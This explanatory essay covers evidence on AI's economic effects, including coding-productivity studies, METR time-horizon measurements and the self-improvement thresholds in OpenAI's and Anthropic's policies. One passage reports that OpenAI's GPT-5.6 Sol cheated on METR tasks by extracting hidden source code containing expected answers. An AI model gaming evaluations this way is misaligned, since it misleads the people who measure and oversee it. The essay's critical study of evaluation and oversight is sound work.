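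Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, since the savings he uses come from studies of much weaker models doing narrow tasks. Amodei's is harder to assess because it depends mainly on how much AI will speed up science. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes a different range to him, 10–15%, so either range may be best read as a rough judgment. A high score on office tasks would be compatible with both forecasts.

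### Twice as many changes to the code

Software companies are a good place to test such forecasts because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record much of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before the author merges it into the product.

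The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. For their estimates, they used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. In early 2025, the average active developer in this group opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, that had risen to 44.3, 2.09 times as many.

That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as developers used it more.

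Developers chose when to start using AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Someone who was eager to try AI may have changed other habits in the same month. He and colleagues found no sign that adopters' output was already rising beforehand, but their results depend on the method. Averaged over all the months of AI use, the gain is 22% if they control for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

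These numbers are far below the speedups that Claude estimates for individual tasks. According to Appel and colleagues, a typical software request would take a person 3.3 hours without Claude and about 16 minutes with it, a speedup of more than twelve times. Under Amdahl's law, that is consistent with an overall gain of 1.46 times if such requests make up about a third of a developer's work. Claude may also overestimate how long people take.

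Even a gain of 1.46 may be close to the best case, because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12%, which could easily be due to chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software might therefore gain much less than a start-up from the same model.

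### What happened to the checking

In the first example, checking took eight hours a week. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people did less checking per change. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

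Some of the company's speed may therefore have come from accepting less human oversight. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of their changes, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure would miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. If such problems appear two years later, the early productivity figures will have been too high.

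Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

The number of code changes is also a poor measure of what customers receive. MIT Sloan summarizes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The study found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck may be in testing, design or management approval, which AI speeds up less. Developers may also be writing code that wasn't worth the effort before AI, in which case removing the bottleneck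 would add little value.

A forecaster who measured only coding activity would conclude that AI had nearly tripled output. One who counted releases would find a modest gain, and one who counted downloads might find no effect.

### From output to jobs

Higher output per worker can reduce employment or leave it unchanged. If AI makes a company's staff 1.52 times as productive, the company can produce the same amount with 34% fewer people, or 52% more with the same people. Amodei calls these choices "cost savings" and "innovation" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. A company's choice will depend largely on whether customers want 52% more of what it sells, which a test of the model can't show.

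AI can also change who is able to do a job. In an example from Appel and colleagues, Claude can plan itineraries and calculate costs for travel agents, which leaves them with simpler work such as issuing tickets and collecting payments. One economic theory they discuss predicts that more people will then be able to do the job, so employment may rise while wages fall. For property managers, Claude takes over the routine bookkeeping and leaves the negotiations, and the same theory predicts fewer jobs at higher pay. A forecaster who assumed that AI eliminates jobs in proportion to the tasks it can do could therefore wrongly predict a fall in the number of travel agents.

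The best-known evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026). They don't find widespread displacement across the workforce, but they do find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

A 19% gap can overstate the share of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations. Ten of the first group can't find work as programmers and become electricians instead. There are now 90 people in exposed jobs and 110 in the others, a gap of 18%, although all 200 still have work. This is interference again, because AI has changed the comparison group too. Judging by the gap alone, the effect on total employment could be anything from zero to the full gap.

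Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as a different explanation for the gap. The jobs AI can help with are mostly done on a computer, and people can also do these jobs from home. An employer whose experienced staff are rarely in the office may hire fewer beginners because nobody is there to train them, and this could happen even without AI.

Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by looking at jobs that have one trait without the other. A hotel receptionist, for example, answers questions and handles bookings, which AI can help with, but has to be at the front desk. Young people should also be losing ground in jobs like this if AI is responsible for the gap, but not if remote work is. But few occupations clearly have only one of the traits, and those that do may differ in other ways, such as pay or seasonal demand.

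Timing only partly separates AI from other causes. A gap that opened only in 2023 would point toward AI rather than remote work, because remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, began to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

A popular model reaches nearly every employer at once, so researchers have no American labor market without AI to use as a comparison. They instead compare occupations with different estimated exposure to AI, and any other change that affects computer work more than other work can look like an effect of AI.

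Detailed records from a single company don't fully solve the problem. He and colleagues tried to work out how much each of three new Claude models had contributed to the rise in output. As a check, they repeated the analysis with an invented release in August 2025. It appeared to raise output about as much as the real ones did, because use of AI was already climbing throughout the company. They had monthly usage records for each developer and 20 months of data from before the first real release, but they concluded that they couldn't credit the gain to any particular model. Estimating one model's effect on employment before its release is considerably harder.

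### What usage records add

Usage records replace some of the guesswork about what people do with AI. Combining all their reports so far, Appel and colleagues found that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. They also estimated the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully, which often differed from the share of tasks. Claude does only two of a data entry clerk's nine tasks, but one of them, copying information from documents, takes up most of the clerk's time. It does half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the longest.

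This is more useful than a simple count of exposed tasks, but it doesn't show whether Claude replaced anyone's work. Appel and colleagues point out that when a conversation with Claude matches the task of giving a lecture, it's unclear whether any teacher spends less time lecturing. The conversation could come from a student preparing for an exam or a professor preparing a class.

Usage patterns can also reverse quickly. On Claude's website, the share of conversations in which people handed over a task with little further discussion rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. By November it had fallen to 32%, although an analyst extending the earlier trend might reasonably have predicted more than 45% by the end of the year. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features such as memory and file creation led people to collaborate more with Claude. If so, a developer's forecast of how people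 will use a model could be wrong because the developer added a feature three months later.

Companies that connect Claude to their own software use it differently from people on the website. They handed over the task in 64% of records, so website conversations are a misleading guide to how much work businesses automate. But each record contains only one request and one reply. If a company's software sends Claude the same invoice five times before getting a usable answer, the records won't show that the five attempts belong together.

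Anthropic's usage records cover only Claude, so a fall in its use for legal work could mean that lawyers have lost interest in AI or that they have switched to a competitor. Once people copy an answer out of the chat, Anthropic usually can't tell whether they used it, rewrote it or threw it away.

### What the Census adds

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses whether they use AI. It covers firms that use any model or none. On the same survey question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

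These figures are a useful correction to studies of enthusiastic adopters. If nearly four in five American firms don't use AI, the results from the company that He and colleagues studied are weak evidence about the typical firm today. Appel and colleagues' growth estimates assume widespread adoption, and an economist could also use the trend to replace that assumption with a measured adoption rate.

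But the share of firms that use AI doesn't measure their share of the economy. Brookings cites an earlier study in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies, yet those firms accounted for 18% of employment, because large firms were more likely to adopt them. If that pattern still holds, the 22% understates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. It may also overstate the share who use AI themselves, since a company with 10,000 employees can truthfully report using AI when only its marketing department has a subscription.

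A yes-or-no question also treats very different uses as the same. One accounting firm might use a chatbot to polish its emails, while another might rebuild its whole tax practice around AI and cut its prices by a third. Each counts once in the 22%, and the adoption rate won't change if the second firm later takes half of the first one's clients.

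## What task-horizon trends show

Surveys and usage records describe how people use existing models, but a company thinking of rebuilding its tax practice around AI also wants to know what next year's models will be able to do. Many forecasters estimate this by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that METR predicts a model will complete at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

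### How METR builds a time horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a METR researcher gives some examples. In one of the easiest tasks, the model has to pick the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds. In a harder one, it has to write a short script to process a table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the hardest, it has to repair a neural network that someone has partly scrambled, which takes machine learning engineers about eight hours to do reasonably well.

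To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

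The model then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty.

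A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

At the task length where a model's success rate is 50%, it can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

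### From 50% to 95%

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A customer who needs the model to succeed four times out of five therefore has to choose tasks less than a tenth as long.

Those two numbers fix the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

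If h is 289 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes, β is about 0.585. At p = 0.95, the formula then gives a horizon of 289 × (1/19)^(1/0.585), or about two minutes.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The values in the last three rows are extrapolated from the curve and are not a sound basis for business planning. Thomas Kwa, who co-led METR's original study, says that researchers can't fit horizons at 99% reliability or above without a much larger and better set of tasks. They would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in total, and the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect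 model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The 95% figure has a milder version of the same problem. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. Kwa points out that improving at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

A model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had actually failed a few. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The failures on short tasks had flattened the curve fitted to its results, which lowered the 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizon.

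The exact time horizon at 95% success is therefore unknown, but it is probably far shorter than the usually quoted 50% horizon. This matters for claims about AI replacing workers, because Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some milestones. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that took a programmer about four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours in February 2026.

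Task horizons have grown faster recently, but how much faster depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) added new tasks to its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That revision raises the implied growth in horizons from tenfold a year to seventeenfold. A doubling every seven months would give only 3.3-fold growth. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

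The 89-day figure is probably a little too short. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that puts current growth at about tenfold a year, expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The essay argues that developers have been rapidly raising the share of their computing budget spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and that they can't keep raising it at the same rate once it is large.

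### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. No task in the suite took a person more than 30 hours, and few came close. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about five hours to 66.

Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the result substantially. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. With only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to just over seven. Because the human completion times contain errors, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be those whose length METR has overestimated. One rough correction lowers the 12-hour estimate to 7 hours and 38 minutes, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

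In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for the model. Based on this result, the model could be slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. For example, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task (METR, 2026). METR gave three values for the model's horizon, depending on how it scored the cheating.

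Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an eight-hour task. It succeeds honestly four times, cheats twice and fails four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts could therefore put the model's horizon below, at or above eight hours. The first method usually makes the most sense for an employer, because a model can't copy the answer to a job that nobody has done before.

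METR has since changed what it tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five selected tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument (METR, 2026). In November, it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

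The November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extended the coding trend to all research work would have missed these weaknesses.

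### Why the slope may survive bad measurements

Kwa argues that the long-run rate of growth matters more than any single model's horizon, and that METR can measure the rate much better. The table below supports him. It shows the doubling time from March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was four minutes, to February 2026, using the middle and both ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings since GPT-4 | Months per doubling |
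|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 12 hours | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 66 hours | 10.0 | 3.5 |

The highest horizon is more than twelve times the lowest, but the slowest doubling time is only about 1.6 times the fastest. Horizons have grown so much that even a large error at one end of the trend changes the estimated growth rate only modestly.

An error that affects all tasks by the same proportion doesn't change the rate at which horizons grow. If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as high as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. Errors that grow with task length are more worrying. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR has no human times for most of its longer tasks, so the apparent acceleration in 2025 could partly reflect bad guesses about their length.

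*How to game the METR plot*, an essay by an outside critic, raises the more basic objection that a developer could considerably raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on tasks similar to METR's. In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas where developers were already working to improve their models.

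The critic also suspects that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. In a reply, a METR employee shows that other curves give an exponential trend too. The employee explains that the trend is exponential because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores rise by a roughly constant amount each year. The critic largely accepts this.

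The trend looks less dramatic in raw scores. One commenter notes that o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%. The nine-point gain from o3 to Opus 4.5 corresponds to a roughly threefold increase in the time horizon. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures how much more useful Opus 4.5 is to an employer. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

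### From software to other work

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work, which makes the trend much weaker evidence of economic change. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio applied to a model with a 12-hour horizon in software, its horizon for such tasks would be between 7 and 18 minutes. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

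Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences. Software can score every task automatically, which leaves little room for taste or judgment. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to conserve a limited resource. Mistakes have severe consequences in few of the tasks, whereas a programmer who deletes a customer's database at work can't simply try again.

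METR checked whether this matters by scoring its tasks for "messiness", using 16 ways in which real work tends to differ from a benchmark. Models did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that models also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Rapid progress at well-defined programming is relevant to anyone who employs programmers, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace office workers. But this progress is weak evidence about managers, nurses or salespeople.

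METR's task lengths also overstate how long the work would take an employer's experienced staff. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for three years might do it in 20 minutes. An employer who uses METR's chart to decide which work to take away from experienced staff will therefore overestimate what the model can do.

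Data from inside AI companies suggests how large this effect is. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The forecasts infer the horizons of newer models from a general index of AI capability, which may account for part of the gap. METR's own 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, or 15 times the OpenAI figure.

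Much of the remaining gap may exist because METR and OpenAI count different people's time. Naam reports estimates that a field expert could be as much as ten times faster than the programmers METR uses. At that ratio, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take one of METR's contractors 160 minutes, not far short of four hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that METR's measurements and OpenAI's records may be compatible, even though their hours are not equivalent.

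OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows rapid improvement. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at about 23% reliability had probably more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October at 80% reliability, which is closer to what most employers need.

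The kind of work affected the agents' success at least as much as its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of freelance programming jobs, found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate, which makes it even harder to translate horizons into money. Jobs that take longer usually pay more, so a model should fail more often as the price rises. Kwa says he still doesn't know why this didn't happen. Perhaps clients pay extra for urgency or for knowledge of an unusual system, neither of which need make a job harder for a model. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model with a four-hour horizon will take over the cheap jobs first and move steadily up to the expensive ones. The Remote Labor Index gives a similar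 reason for caution, since it found that success didn't fall as jobs took humans longer.

### Why models that could do hour-long tasks didn't take hour-long jobs

In May 2025, the best models had a horizon of roughly an hour. Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why they hadn't automated more work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people were still writing their own.

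Ho accepts that people may have been underusing AI, but gives three reasons that have more to do with the models. First, horizons vary enormously between fields, and METR had measured them mainly in software. If researchers had measured progress with chess, they might have concluded that computers in the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. Second, real work often requires a reliability of 95% or more, and the best model's horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes when measured at an 80% success rate.

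His third reason, missing context, best explains the emails. A model could write a message following up on a conversation about a project, but it lacked information about what the two people had agreed or whether Ho wanted to continue. To provide that information, people might have to record their conversations routinely, which would raise privacy and security problems. Employers can't solve these problems just by waiting for models with longer task horizons.

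Ho's question is more pressing now that measured horizons are at least twelve times as long. Slow adoption is plausibly part of the answer, since many firms don't use AI at all. Still, someone who read METR's chart in 2025 as a schedule for automating office jobs would have expected far more change by the end of 2026.

### Using the trend to forecast

The trend is most useful as a warning, for example to a developer planning its safeguards or a company hiring junior programmers, that models will soon do software tasks they can't do today. Progress has sometimes been faster than the trend implied. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20. Within two months, METR had estimated 12 hours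 for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called her forecast much too conservative.

Dating a particular milestone is much harder. METR's original study projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 89 days gives January 2027, while a doubling every seven months gives the spring of 2028. Allowing for METR's interval around the 12-hour estimate widens the range to between June 2026 (high end, faster rate) and about January 2029 (low end, slower rate).

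Forecasts that allow the doubling time to change are even less certain. Kwa discusses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes that each doubling may be easier than the last. Changing how much easier each doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and researchers have little data for choosing the right value.

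The meaning of a month-long horizon is also unclear. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, but every task in METR's suite is self-contained. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need as much feedback from a manager as a human employee does. An accounting firm couldn't tell from a model's horizon whether to replace its staff or hire more people to supervise the model.

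METR's horizons also can't reliably show which developer is ahead. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, OpenAI would have needed nearly three months after Opus 4.6's February release to catch up. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of METR's interval, and GPT-5.2's was about six hours, Anthropic had no lead.

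## Measuring the acceleration of AI research

Developers can see one kind of advantage before release because they are usually the first to use their own models. Frontier companies often use new models in their own research before the public gets them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025.

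Research acceleration is the factor by which AI use shortens the time needed for a given amount of research progress. If a new model lets Anthropic do a year's research in six months, the factor is two. A developer can only guess this factor when the model finishes training, and needs months of using the model before it can estimate the factor from its own records. AI research is therefore only a partial exception to the argument that nobody can measure advantage before release.

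Even an accurate estimate of a developer's acceleration doesn't show how far ahead it is, because its lead also depends on its rivals' pace. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, in the next year it will make progress that used to take 24 months, while the rival makes 12 months' worth, so the gap will grow to 18 months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the gap will stay at six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now make in three months.

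### When OpenAI would have to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI gives two ways to reach Critical:

- **Leading indicator.** The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
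- **Lagging indicator.** The model causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must also be able to sustain this pace for several months.

Testers could in principle find a superhuman research agent before it had sped up any research. OpenAI can observe the lagging indicator only after the speedup, because it is a result of the speedup. The High threshold is worded like a capability, but OpenAI can't apply it without knowing how much the model helps its own staff.

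*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the lagging indicator would trigger a halt far too late. If OpenAI works at five times its 2024 pace for six months and needs a seventh to confirm it, it will have made 35 months of progress at the 2024 pace (7 × 5) before the threshold requires it to stop. The essay takes "several months" to mean six and also arrives at roughly three years. It adds that a company moving five times as fast would probably not stay at five for long.

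Requiring a speedup to last for months is defensible because a short burst of progress can be luck. A developer that happened to finish two good models in the same spring would appear to have accelerated, and a rule that halted it immediately would often be wrong. OpenAI could guard against such false alarms and still act earlier by requiring a smaller speedup for the same number of months. At twice the 2024 pace, for example, seven months would bring 14 months of progress.

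The leading indicator is meant to solve this problem, but OpenAI doesn't say how it would recognize a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is also vague, since OpenAI doesn't define a generation or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The essay points out that even Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range.

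The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. This rule would be clearer, but nobody could apply it with METR's time-horizon tasks as of May 2026, because two working months are about 334 hours and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The case for an independent decision is stronger, since the essay reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

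### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold for automated research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains can be met in two ways. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could make as much progress in one year as it would in two without significant help from AI.

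A doubled pace counts under Anthropic's policy only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Anthropic must also think that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who each get twice as much done may still have to wait for the same computers.

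On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In a safety report published a day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling.

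Anthropic allows expectations to count, which avoids the worst delay in OpenAI's lagging test. Anthropic has reason to worry about delay, since it admits in a November 2 version of the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. But outsiders can't check its forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

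The earlier evidence put the acceleration so close to a factor of two that small choices could affect whether the estimate fell above or below it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall factor above two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

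METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved lean toward thinking it had not. Experts with the same confidential data therefore couldn't settle whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold four months earlier.

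### Two years of progress in one

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to training data, unreleased models' test results and about 15 interviews with employees. Their own estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain and that the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

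The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

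METR then had to estimate how much of the speedup came from AI. It is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. The 80% is a judgment because METR can't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

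The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also overstate how fast models are improving at other tasks. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly during the baseline period, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. But the estimate could be too low as a forecast if AI takes over more kinds of research and speeds up progress further.

An outsider who followed only released models might have missed the change. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's estimate in the safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

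### Employees who feel 12 times as productive

Asking employees how much AI helps them is much easier than measuring the effect directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Claude Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a speedup of several times plausible but says the true figure was probably somewhat lower than four.

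The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, double what employees had reported a few months earlier. But METR found that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as normal.

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them. The two figures also measure different things. An employee may write an analysis 12 times as fast but still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

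In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticized the company's use of surveys. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, and cited a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it.

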